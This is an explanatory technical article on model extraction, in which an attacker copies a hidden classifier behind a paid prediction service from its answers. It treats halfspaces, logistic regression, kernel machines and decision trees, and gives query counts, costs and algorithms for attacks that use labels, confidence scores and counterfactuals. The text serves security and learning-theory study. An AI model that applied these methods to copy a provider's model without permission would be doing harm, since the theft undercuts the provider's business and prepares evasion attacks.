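# Active learning and the cost of copying a hidden classifier: halfspaces, decision trees and neural networks

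## What is copied, what a query returns and how a copy is scored

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model without seeing inside it, using only the answers it gives to inputs. Active learning is an older branch of machine learning in which the learner picks the examples it wants labelled, in the hope of needing fewer of them. An attacker who pays for each answer wants a good copy from as few answers as possible, and for some kinds of model the theory of active learning gives guarantees about how many are needed. Researchers disagree about how far these guarantees apply, and much of the disagreement depends on what the model is, what each answer contains and what counts as a good copy.

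Classifiers are usually copied from prediction services. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers train models in the cloud or use ready-made ones, typically for a charge per query. In the common arrangement, the customer sends an input through a programming interface and receives a prediction, while the model's architecture and parameters stay hidden (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The hidden classifier is the target, and the attacker's reconstruction is the copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which reported the first such attacks on these services, recorded a minimum price at Google of $0.50 per 1,000 queries. At that rate a few hundred queries cost cents and a million cost $500, so whether copying is worthwhile depends on the number of queries.

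The most obvious reason to copy a classifier is to avoid paying for queries. A customer who expects to make many queries can buy just enough answers to build a copy, then use the copy for free. This also undermines the business of a provider who hoped to recover the cost of training through query charges. A copy can also help with other attacks. A spammer with a copy of a spam filter can test as many messages on it as they like, and many methods for inferring private training data work better when the attacker can inspect the model's parameters. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) calls copying for one's own use "theft" and copying to prepare for another attack "reconnaissance".

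### Three kinds of target

A classifier takes an input, here a list of d numbers called features, and assigns it to one of a few classes. The simplest classifier considered here is the halfspace, which labels a point by which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Its formula is f(x) = sign(⟨w, x⟩ + b), where w is the normal vector, perpendicular to the boundary, ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and b shifts the boundary away from the origin. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, the point (1, 0) gives 0.6, which is on the positive side, and (1, −1) gives −0.2, which is on the negative side. When b is zero, only the direction of a point matters, so (1, 0) and (100, 0) always share a label. Logistic regression, a very widely used classifier, has the same kind of boundary and also gives a confidence for each label.

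A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. A lender might use one to refuse anyone with an income under 30,000, then refuse anyone else who has defaulted before, and approve the rest. That tree has three leaves, the end points that hold the labels. Each leaf covers a region of the input space where every input gets the same label.

A ReLU network is a neural network whose layers each apply a linear map and then replace every negative number with zero. The second operation is called the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, the network g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has one input and two hidden units, and it puts x in the positive class when g(x) exceeds 0.5. The function g is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls from there, so the positive class is the interval between 0.5 and 1.5, which no single halfspace can pick out. The graph of g consists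 of straight pieces that meet at kinks, one for each hidden unit. Larger networks are also piecewise linear, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

### What an answer may contain

The least a query can return is the predicted class alone, which is called label-only access. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list richer answers in order: the label with its confidence score, the scores of the k likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers a network computes before rescaling them into scores that sum to one. Services that host decision trees may also return an identifier for the leaf that the input reached. Some services explain a decision by returning a counterfactual, the nearest input that would have received a different label. Attackers can use both leaf identifiers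 and counterfactuals.

Query responses differ greatly in how much information they carry. In a two-class problem, a label carries at most one bit, so an attacker with q labels can distinguish at most 2^q candidate copies, however they choose the queries. A score printed to many decimal places carries dozens of bits. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed cloud services, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision scores along with the label.

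### Learning from labels alone

Learning settings differ in how much freedom the learner has over the inputs, and *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) arranges them from the weakest learner to the strongest. In passive learning, the examples are random draws from some distribution, each with its label. In pool-based active learning, the learner has a fixed set of unlabelled draws and chooses which to have labelled, basing each choice on the answers so far. In query synthesis, also called learning with membership queries, the learner may construct any point and ask for its label. Synthesized points have a poor reputation when people do the labelling, because people may not recognise them as anything. A prediction service can label them without this difficulty, which is one reason why *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and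 Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) treats query synthesis as the natural description of an attacker.

The usual goal has two parameters. The copy should err on at most a share ε of the inputs, and the learner should reach such a copy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for bad luck in the random draws. The query complexity is the number of answers needed to meet a given ε and δ. (Many papers call the same quantity label complexity.)

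The standard example has one feature x, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and a target that labels x as 1 when it is at least some hidden threshold θ and as 0 otherwise. This is a halfspace in one dimension. A passive learner can set the copy's threshold at the smallest example labeled 1. The copy is then wrong only between θ and that example, so its error exceeds ε only if none of the m random examples fell within ε above θ. The chance of that is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so m = ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep this chance at or below δ. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,996 examples. For a fixed δ, the number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

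A learner with query synthesis can ask for the label of 0.5, then of 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the interval in which θ can lie, so after log2(1/ε) answers, rounded up, the interval is at most ε long. For ε = 0.001 that takes 10 answers, since 2^10 = 1,024. This always works, so the number of answers doesn't depend on δ. The gap between binary search and random examples widens quickly as ε shrinks. An error of one in a million takes 20 answers by binary search and about three million random examples at the same δ.

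The learner does not need synthesized points for this. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* sets out the example with a pool, where the learner draws m unlabelled points, sorts them, and uses binary search to find where the hidden labels change from 0 to 1. With a pool of 2,996 points, the search takes at most 12 labels, and the learner can infer the rest. A pool drawn from the true distribution also shows where the inputs lie, which is an advantage because halving the length of an interval halves the error only when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

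Two concepts extend the threshold example to richer classes. The version space is the set of candidates that agree with all the answers so far. For thresholds it is an interval, which binary search halves with each query. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the thresholds above, since none of them can label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. For halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions, it is d. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023), a passive learner can meet the goal for a class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For halfspaces through the origin, *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives the standard noise-free requirement as a constant times (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε random examples.

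Dasgupta uses a counting argument to show how few labels an active learner might hope to need. A class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most about m^d different ways. If every query could halve the remaining possibilities, d·log m labels would be enough to identify the correct labelling. Since m is roughly d/ε, the number of labels would grow with the logarithm of 1/ε. Whether such queries exist depends on the class and on the points that the learner may use. Zhu reads the literature as showing that exponential savings appear mostly for fairly simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and under favourable noise conditions.

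All of this assumes the realizable case, in which the target belongs to the class the learner searches and every answer is the target's true label. In the agnostic case, there may be no candidate that fits all the answers, and the learner aims only for an error within ε of the best candidate's. An attacker who guesses the wrong kind of model can end up in the agnostic case even if the answers contain no randomness. For example, suppose an attacker tries to copy the small ReLU network above with a threshold, and inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 2. The best threshold is 0.5, which still mislabels everything from 1.5 to 2, a quarter of the inputs. An agnostic learner with ε = 0.001 would then be guaranteed only an error of at most 0.251. If a service deliberately falsifies some of its answers, there may also be no candidate that fits them all.

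### Answers that turn learning into algebra

When queries return real numbers, a linear model can be copied by solving equations instead of searching. A linear regression model has the form f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d, with d + 1 unknown coefficients. Each answer gives one linear equation in those coefficients, so the answers to d + 1 suitably independent inputs determine them exactly.

Logistic regression needs one extra step. Its score for the positive class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, so the attacker first recovers t as ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a target with two features returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.731 for (1, 0) and 0.119 for (0, 1). The corresponding values of t are about −1, 1 and −2. The first gives b = −1, the second gives w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ = −1. These three queries determine the whole model, including its boundary 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.

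Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic models they had trained on public data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the targets on every input tested, with scores that differed by less than one part in a billion. On Google's platform the queries would have cost under ten cents. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch, so the attack is not active learning in the sense of adapting to the answers. The number of queries does not grow as ε shrinks, down to the precision of the printed scores. It also does not depend on the size of the training set, so a model trained on millions of records is no harder to copy than one trained on a few hundred.

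With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but fitting them is still a well-behaved optimisation problem for this family of models. In the same experiments, a multiclass logistic model with 530 unknown parameters was copied perfectly with 530 queries. The method is poorly suited to decision trees because their scores do not vary continuously with the input. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, without the scores, their attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries for multiclass linear models and neural networks, so a query count is hard to interpret without knowing what each query returned.

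### Scoring the copy

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true label, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the target's label, right or wrong. The two can differ when the target makes mistakes. If the target is wrong on two of ten test inputs, a copy that matches it on all ten has 100% fidelity but 80% accuracy.

| Copy | Wrong on inputs | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
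| A | 9 and 10 | 80% | 100% |
| B | 1 and 2 | 80% | 60% |
| C | none | 100% | 80% |

Copies A and B are equally accurate, yet B disagrees with the target on four inputs out of ten. Copy C is more accurate than the target, so it cannot match the target's output on every input. A thief would choose C for its accuracy, while someone preparing an evasion attack would choose A, because an input that fools A is more likely to fool the target too. The maximum possible disagreement between a copy and its target shrinks as both become more accurate. If each is right on 97% of inputs, they must agree on at least 94%.

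Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured disagreement both on held-out data resembling the training set and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. One of their neural-network copies, built from 1,112 queries, matched its target on 98.2% of the held-out data but on 94.3% of the uniform points.

Functional equivalence removes this dependence by requiring the copy and the target to agree on every possible input. Their weights may still differ. In the network g above, replacing ReLU(x) with ReLU(3x)/3 changes no output, so no number of queries can reveal which version the service runs. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no efficient general test is known or expected. In practice, researchers use a weaker, numerical version. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural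 Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) require the outputs to differ by no more than a tiny amount on all but a tiny share of inputs.

For halfspaces through the origin, theorists often use geometric error, the distance ‖w* − w‖ between the unit normal vectors of the target and the copy. This error does not depend on the distribution of inputs, which makes it convenient but limits it as a measure of success. If the inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a geometric error of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 0.1 radians between the boundaries and to disagreement on about 3% of inputs. The same error can mean disagreement on nearly all inputs if they are concentrated in the thin wedge between the two boundaries.

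### Four views of what active learning buys

Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that extraction is active learning, and that algorithms which learn halfspaces and some decision trees from few labels are therefore already attacks that need few queries. Other researchers extend the claim to deep networks, citing experiments in which well-chosen queries produced good copies with a fraction of the usual number. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the attacker's unlabelled data and training method matter more than the choice of queries, at least when the goal is accuracy. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treat a ReLU network as a set of equations and solve for its weights, much as one would for the coefficients of a linear model, instead of training a copy on the network's answers.

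## Extraction as active learning: the case from halfspaces

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the resemblance between an active learner and a paying attacker to define extraction formally, and gave a short proof that every query-synthesis learner is also an attack. Each advance in query synthesis is therefore a new threat to anyone who runs a paid prediction service, and withholding confidence scores is no longer much of a defence. The case is strongest for halfspaces, for which learning theory has both fast algorithms and a lower bound on the number of labels any algorithm needs.

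### The extraction experiment

The definition is a game, like many security definitions in cryptography. The game has a fixed class F of classifiers, an error function Err that measures how far a copy is from the target, a threshold ε and a limit of q queries. The server holds a target f* from F. The attacker knows F but not f*. In each round the attacker picks an input x and the server returns f*(x). After at most q rounds the attacker submits a copy f̂, and the game outputs 1 if Err(f̂) ≤ ε and 0 if not.

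An attacker carries out an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ against the class F if, for every target f* in F,

Pr[the experiment outputs 1] ≥ γ,

where the probability is over the attacker's own random choices. The word "every" is demanding. A procedure that copies most halfspaces cheaply but fails on a few of them does not meet the definition, however well it does on average.

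Suppose L is a query-synthesis learner whose query complexity is at most q(ε, δ) for every target in F. Then there is an ε-extraction attack with complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ.

To prove it, let the attacker run L. Whenever L asks for the label of some point x, the attacker sends x to the server and passes the answer back. When L stops, the attacker puts forward L's copy. The server accepts any point that L constructs and replies with f*(x), which is exactly what L would have received from its ordinary labeller. L's output therefore has the same distribution in both settings, so

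Pr[the experiment outputs 1] = Pr[Err(L's copy) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

L's guarantee covers every target in F, so this does too, and the attacker has sent no query that L did not ask for.

Conversely, a label-only attacker who meets the definition is a query-synthesis learner, so any lower bound on learning is also a lower bound on extraction. The proof is short because it assumes that the attacker knows the class, that the server answers truthfully and accepts arbitrary points, and that the learner has a guarantee for the error function used. Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose query synthesis over pool-based learning because they wanted an attacker who knows nothing about the distribution of real inputs. Such an attacker cannot aim for low error on that distribution, so for halfspaces they used geometric error instead.

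### The size of the promised saving

Passive learning of a halfspace requires about d/ε random examples, leaving out terms for δ and logarithmic factors. The best active learners need about d·log(1/ε) labels, at least for well-behaved input distributions. For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, d/ε is 640,000 and d·log2(1/ε) is about 850. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the constants are missing. Halving ε doubles the first number and adds 64 to the second.

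Freedom to choose queries does not produce the saving by itself. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009), in *Analysis of Perceptron-Based Active Learning*, proved that the Perceptron, a classical algorithm that adjusts its halfspace after each mistake, needs on the order of 1/ε² labels even in an active setting. That is a worse dependence on ε than ordinary passive learning has. They then modified the adjustment and added a rule for deciding which points to query, and proved that the new algorithm needs only about d·log(1/ε) labels when the data are uniform over the unit sphere. (Halfspaces that put few inputs in one class, and learners confined to a small pool, can lose much of this saving.)

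### Searching one feature at a time

The oldest attack that Chandrasekaran's group considered comes from work on spam. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who wants to get a message past a filter while keeping it as close as possible to an ideal sales pitch. They stressed that this spammer does not need to learn the whole decision boundary. But for linear filters with continuous features, their method begins by estimating every weight, so it also works as an extraction attack.

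For example, suppose a classifier labels a point positive when 2x₁ − x₂ > 1, and the attacker starts with one positive point, (2, 0), and one negative point, (0, 1). The attacker changes the features of the positive point one at a time to match the negative point. Changing the first feature gives (0, 0), and the label flips, so the first feature has a non-zero weight. The weight is positive because the label is positive at the larger value. The attacker can set this weight to 1, since multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number does not move the boundary.

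Binary search between (0, 0) and (2, 0) finds that the label flips at (0.5, 0). The attacker steps back by one unit to (−0.5, 0), which falls short of the threshold by exactly 1 on the new scale. From there the attacker changes only the second feature, doubling the step until the label flips, and then uses binary search to locate the flip at (−0.5, −2). A move of −2 made up a shortfall of 1, so the second weight is −0.5. The recovered weights, 1 and −0.5, are proportional to the true weights, 2 and −1.

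With d features, the attacker needs at most d queries to find the starting feature and then runs one such search for each of the others. If a very large move in either direction doesn't change the label, the attacker treats that feature's weight as zero. Lowd and Meek proved that the procedure finds each weight to within a factor of 1 + ε with a polynomial number of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the number on the order of d·log(1/(aε)), where a is the smallest weight (in absolute value) divided by the length of the whole weight vector. The number depends on a because a feature with a tiny weight has to move a long way before the label flips. If its weight is a thousandth of the reference weight, the search needs about ten extra doublings. The attacker therefore uses queries to find every weight to the same relative precision, including small ones that hardly affect the direction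 of the boundary.

### Shrinking the version space

A more efficient attacker would choose each query for what it reveals about the whole weight vector w. For halfspaces through the origin, only the direction of w matters, so the candidates are the points of the unit sphere in d dimensions. An answer y (+1 or −1) to a query x rules out every w for which y·⟨x, w⟩ is negative, which removes the part of the sphere on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The version space is what remains. Ideally, each query would halve its surface area, as binary search does for thresholds, but finding such a cut in many dimensions requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

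Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replaced the awkward region with an ellipsoid. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find the largest ellipsoid that is consistent with all the answers so far and has its centre μ on the unit sphere. If a matrix S describes the ellipsoid's shape, consistency with the answer y to the query x means y·⟨x, μ⟩ ≥ ‖Sx‖. Finding the largest such ellipsoid is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently.
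2. Consider only queries x perpendicular to μ, so that the cut passes through the centre.
3. Among those, send the one that cuts across the ellipsoid's longest direction.

A cut through the centre removes exactly half of the ellipsoid whichever label comes back. Each candidate w in the ellipsoid has a mirror image through the centre, w′ = 2μ − w. Since ⟨x, μ⟩ = 0, we have ⟨x, w′⟩ = −⟨x, w⟩, so every answer rules out one member of each pair and keeps the other. Cuts in arbitrary directions through the centre may still flatten the ellipsoid into a thin sheet, which has almost no volume but contains candidates that are far apart. The last step guards against this. In experiments with 25 dimensions and a target error of 0.0001, the algorithm used less than 3% of the queries needed by uncertainty sampling, which queries a random point on the current copy's boundary.

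None of this proves how fast the error falls. After each answer the algorithm fits a new ellipsoid, which may lie somewhere else entirely, so halving the old one does not guarantee that the new one is half the size. The rate comes from a fit to experiments. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues drew random targets in 25, 50 and 75 dimensions, ran up to 1,000 queries on each, and found that the geometric error after m queries was approximately e^(−m/2d). Solving for m gives 2d·ln(1/ε), or about 1,180 queries for d = 64 and ε = 0.0001. (The logarithm here is the natural one; with base 2 the formula would give about 1,700.)

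Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote this figure as "approximately 2d log(1/ε)" and conclude from it that an extraction attack exists with confidence 1. Strictly, that does not follow, because their definition requires success on every target, and runs on random targets cannot establish that.

### Reducing the problem to circles

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, by Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, presents a different algorithm that does come with the proof. The algorithm, called dimension coupling, splits the search in d dimensions into d − 1 searches in two dimensions.

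The attacker starts with d perpendicular unit vectors, such as the coordinate axes, and picks any two. For queries in the plane they span, the labels depend only on the projection of the target's normal vector w* onto that plane. The direction of this projection is a point on a circle, so the attacker can find it by binary search. The first answer narrows it to a half-circle, and each later answer halves the arc. After T answers the arc has length 2π/2^T, so its midpoint is within π/2^T of the right direction, and ⌈log2(π/ε)⌉ answers reduce the error to at most ε. The attacker then replaces the two vectors with a unit vector in the direction found, which leaves d − 1 perpendicular vectors, and repeats. After d − 1 searches, the one remaining vector is the attacker's copy of w*.

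Suppose, for example, that w* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The search in the plane of the first two axes finds the direction (0.894, 0.447, 0), which has the right ratio of 2 to 1. The next search combines this direction with the third axis and finds that w* is 0.745 times this direction plus 0.667 times the unit vector along the third axis. Multiplying out gives (0.667, 0.333, 0.667), which is w*.

Small errors in each search carry over to the next, and most of the proof controls them. Chen and colleagues showed that if every search is accurate to within ε (and ε is at most 5/18), the final error is at most 5ε(d − 1). For a final error of 0.0001 in 64 dimensions, each of the 63 searches must be accurate to about 0.0000003, which takes 24 answers per search and 1,512 in total. If all the answers are true, the method always reaches this accuracy with that many answers, whatever the target, so by the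 reduction it is an extraction attack with confidence 1.

The proved figure is higher than the one fitted for the version-space algorithm, but it is a worst case. When Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in 25 and 50 dimensions, dimension coupling reached lower errors with the same number of queries. It also ran about a thousand times faster, because it doesn't solve an optimisation problem at each step. They also designed it to handle randomly flipped answers, which the version-space algorithm cannot do.

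### How few answers could be enough?

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of labels any such method needs. Each label carries at most one bit, so a learner that makes no random choices can produce at most 2^q different copies from q labels. Each copy succeeds only for targets within distance ε of it, which form a small cap on the unit sphere. For the learner to succeed on every target, the caps around its possible copies must cover the whole sphere, so 2^q must be at least 1 divided by the share of the sphere that one cap covers.

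For small ε that share is about ε^(d−1)/c, where c depends only on the dimension and is about 20 when d = 64. With ε = 0.0001 this gives

q ≥ 63·log2(10,000) + log2(20) ≈ 837.1 + 4.3 = 841.4,

so no label-only attacker can guarantee this error with fewer than 842 answers. In general the floor grows as d·log(1/ε), and both Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues credit the argument to Dasgupta and colleagues. The 1,512 answers of dimension coupling are 1.8 times the floor, so there is little left for a cleverer algorithm to save.

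Random choices do not help the attacker much. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere, the chance of success after q answers is at most 2^q times the fraction of the sphere that one cap covers. With 832 answers, that is at most about one in 700. Prior knowledge can help because it leaves less of the sphere to cover. For example, an attacker who already knew the sign of every weight would need up to 64 fewer answers.

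### The attacks on trained halfspaces

Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained halfspaces on public data sets and attacked them with both query-synthesis algorithms, using only labels. The largest halfspace had 64 features and was trained on handwritten digits. The version-space algorithm copied it to a geometric error of 0.0001 with 900 queries, 7% above the lower bound of 842. At the Amazon price they used, $0.0001 per query, the attack would have cost $0.09. Every run converged within two minutes.

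That is considerably better than the 1,180 queries the fitted formula predicts, so the formula seems to be only a rough description. The runs ended when the distance between the copy and the target fell below ε, but a real attacker cannot measure that distance. When the experimenters instead stopped the attack once the copy had changed little over its most recent updates, the error and the number of queries were comparable.

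If the service had returned precise scores, an equation-solving attack like that of Tramèr and colleagues would have needed about 65 queries. Withholding the scores raised the number of queries about fourteenfold and the cost from under a cent to nine cents, so hiding scores hardly deters anyone from copying a halfspace of this size.

The same experiments included the feature-by-feature search as a baseline.

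| Data set | Geometric error reached | Queries, feature-by-feature search | Queries relative to dimension coupling at error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.665 | 1,879 | 2.62 times |
| Breast cancer | 0.162 | 940 | 3.19 times |
| Wine | 0.071 | 189 | 1.67 times |

On the breast cancer data, the version-space algorithm needed 400 queries to bring the error below 0.0001. The baseline used more than twice as many (940 in the paper's table, 970 in its text), and its error was still over a thousand times larger. On the digits data, the baseline's copy was poor. Its geometric error of 0.665 corresponds to an angle of about 39 degrees between its boundary and the original's. If the inputs were spread evenly over all directions, such a copy would mislabel more than a fifth of them.

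Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline was not built to minimise geometric error. But Lowd and Meek proved that it can find every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε, which would keep the geometric error to roughly ε at most. The large errors in the table presumably reflect a coarse tolerance. A finer tolerance would have required more queries, so a comparison at equal error should favour the newer algorithms by a wider margin.

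### Kernel machines

Many practical classifiers have curved boundaries. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the halfspace that leaves the widest gap between them. A kernel SVM does this after mapping the inputs to a space with more features, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original space. Its label is the sign of a score, ŷ(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b, where the xᵢ are some of the training points and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. If the new space has finitely many dimensions, an attacker can in principle run a halfspace algorithm in it, provided that every query there corresponds to an actual input. The radial basis function kernel maps inputs to a space of infinitely many dimensions, so a bound proportional to d gives no finite limit there.

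For these targets, Chandrasekaran and colleagues improved a heuristic from Tramèr and colleagues called adaptive retraining. The original trains a copy on some labelled points, uses line search to find new points near the target's boundary, has them labelled and retrains. Each step of the line search is a query to the target. The improved version generates random points and scores them with the attacker's own copy, which requires no queries. It then queries the target only on the point with the score closest to zero, where the copy is least sure of the label, and retrains.

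| Data set | Queries before | Test accuracy before | Queries after | Test accuracy after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% | 11 times |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% | 9 times |
| Adult | 10,901 | 96.98% | 48 | 98.2% | 227 times |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% | 5 times |

The paper's text reports savings of 5 to 224 times, though its table implies a slightly higher maximum. More importantly, accuracy fell on three of the four data sets, by about three to four percentage points. On the mushroom data, this raised the error rate from 1.5% to 5.5%. Less accurate copies need fewer queries whatever the method. If the number of queries grew in proportion to 1/error, as it does in passive learning, the higher error alone would account for a saving of 3.7 times on the mushroom data, leaving a factor of only about 3 for better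 queries. For breast cancer and diabetes, the remaining factor would be less than 2. This correction is rough, since adaptive retraining is not passive learning, but it makes the typical gain look modest.

The adult data set is the exception, with a copy that took far fewer queries and was more accurate. One result so different from the others is weak evidence of what to expect on a new target. The reduction still applies to kernel machines, but it only transfers a guarantee that some learner already has, and active selection has none here.

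### Geometric error and real inputs

Even for halfspaces, the guarantees concern the angle between the hidden boundary and the copied one, while most attackers care about labels on real inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that there is often no direct correlation between the angle and how well the copy labels those inputs.

The mismatch can make the attack look harder than it is. Suppose one feature is always zero in practice, like a corner pixel that is always blank. Its weight never affects a real label, but the attacker still uses queries to learn it because it counts towards the geometric error. Or suppose that every real input, scaled to length 1, lies at least 0.05 from the target's boundary. Replacing w* with w changes an input's score by |⟨w − w*, x⟩|, which is at most ‖w − w*‖. Any copy with a geometric error below 0.05 therefore agrees with the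 target on every real input. In 64 dimensions, reaching an error of 0.05 takes at least 277 answers, about a third of the minimum for 0.0001.

It can also make the attack look easier than it is, when many real inputs fall in the thin wedge between the two boundaries. So although the 900 queries on the digits data produced a very precise boundary, an attacker cannot tell from the number alone how often the copy will be right.

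### When the service explains its decisions

Linear classifiers remain common in regulated fields such as banking, partly because regulators want decisions that people can understand. The same demand encourages services to return counterfactuals (the nearest inputs with a different label) to users such as rejected loan applicants. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, worked out how many counterfactuals an attacker needs to recover a linear classifier exactly. The number depends on how the service measures distance.

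With Euclidean distance, one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary. A ball growing around the original input first touches the boundary at the counterfactual, and the line from the centre to that point is perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker therefore learns both the normal vector and a point on the boundary. For the boundary 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 and the input (3, 0), the counterfactual is (1.8, 0.6). The step between them, (−1.2, 0.6), is a multiple of the normal vector (2, −1), and substituting the counterfactual gives the threshold of 3. The attacker then needs one label to determine which side is positive. The result holds for every distance that comes from a differentiable norm, which is roughly a norm whose balls have no corners.

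Other common distances have balls with corners. Under the ℓ1 norm, the distance is the sum of the changes to all the features, and under the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest single change. When a ball touches the boundary at a corner, many different boundaries could pass through that point, so one counterfactual no longer determines the boundary's direction. Otto and colleagues proved that d + 1 counterfactuals are enough unless the first input lies on the boundary. The attacker uses the first counterfactual to choose the remaining inputs so that their counterfactuals are independent points on the boundary, and then solves a system of linear equations. In the example above, with the ℓ∞ norm, the input (3, 0) returns (2, 1) and the input (−1, 1) returns (1, −1). Because the example has two dimensions, these two points are enough to determine the whole boundary.

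A service may instead return robust counterfactuals, which stay on the other side of the boundary even if the applicant's details change slightly. These lie some distance past the boundary, but an attacker who knows the size of the safety margin and the label of each original input can correct for it. The attack then takes one robust counterfactual and one label for differentiable norms, and d + 1 of each for norms with corners.

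As with precise scores, none of these counts grows as the permitted error shrinks. If a service with 64 features returned ℓ1 counterfactuals, an attacker could copy its classifier in about 65 queries, whereas label-only access requires at least 842 for an error of 0.0001. The proofs assume that the attacker can submit any real-valued input and that each counterfactual is exactly the nearest one. Services often compute counterfactuals with heuristics that miss the nearest point, and lending data include categories and features that an applicant cannot change, so the bounds do not apply directly to a typical lender.

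## Extraction as active learning: the case from decision trees

For halfspaces, one theorem guarantees a precise copy of any target from close to the minimum number of labels. The guarantees for decision trees are weaker, each in a different way. One algorithm copies every small tree from labels alone, but the copy is a formula instead of a tree, and the error bound holds only for uniformly random inputs. A bound from 2026 limits the number of labels in the usual sense of active learning, but for trees of depth three and a million inputs, it is more than a million labels. An attack from 2025 recovers trees exactly, but only if every answer includes the nearest input with a different label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite the labels-only algorithm as evidence that trees are open to extraction, but their experiments used another method, which has no guarantee in that setting.

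### Writing a tree as a sum

The labels-only algorithm comes from *Learning Decision Trees Using the Fourier Spectrum* (Kushilevitz and Mansour, 1993). It applies to trees whose features are all yes-or-no questions, coded here as +1 for yes and −1 for no.

Suppose a lender's tree first asks whether the applicant is an existing customer (x₁). It approves existing customers who repaid earlier loans on time (x₂) and new customers whose income is high enough (x₃). The application form has 17 other features, which the tree ignores. With +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, the whole tree is

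f(x) = ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₃.

For an existing customer, x₁ = 1, so the last two terms cancel and the first two add up to x₂. For a new customer, x₁ = −1, and the sum reduces to x₃.

Products of features such as x₁x₂ are called parities. Any function f of n yes-or-no features can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the 2^n parities, and the weights are called its Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a parity is 2·Pr[f agrees with it] − 1, where the probability is over uniformly random inputs. The lender's tree agrees with x₂ on three quarters of all inputs, so the coefficient of x₂ is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. With 20 features, the tree has 1,048,576 coefficients, and all but four are zero.

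Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) explain in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees* why small trees never have many large coefficients. The leaf for existing customers who repaid on time can be written as (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2, which equals 1 for inputs that reach the leaf and 0 for all others. Multiplying this out gives four parities, each with a coefficient of ¼, so the coefficients sum to 1. A leaf k tests deep gives 2^k parities with coefficients of ±2^(−k), whose absolute values again sum to 1. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so f is the sum of these expressions, each multiplied by its leaf's label. The absolute values of the coefficients of a tree with m leaves therefore sum to at most m.

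An attacker can then ignore every coefficient smaller than ε/m. The resulting mean squared error equals the sum of the squares of the ignored coefficients, which is at most (ε/m)·m = ε. The remaining coefficients give a sum h with at most m²/ε terms, and the copy labels each input with the sign of h. Wherever that sign is wrong, h differs from f by at least 1, so the copy mislabels at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

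### Finding the large coefficients with queries

Estimating a million coefficients one at a time would take too long, so Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm searches for the large ones feature by feature. It divides the parities into those that contain x₁ and those that don't, then divides each group by x₂, and so on. The weight of a group is the sum of its squared coefficients. An attacker looking for coefficients of size θ or more can drop any group with a weight below θ², because it cannot contain one. All the squared coefficients of f add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² groups remain at each level.

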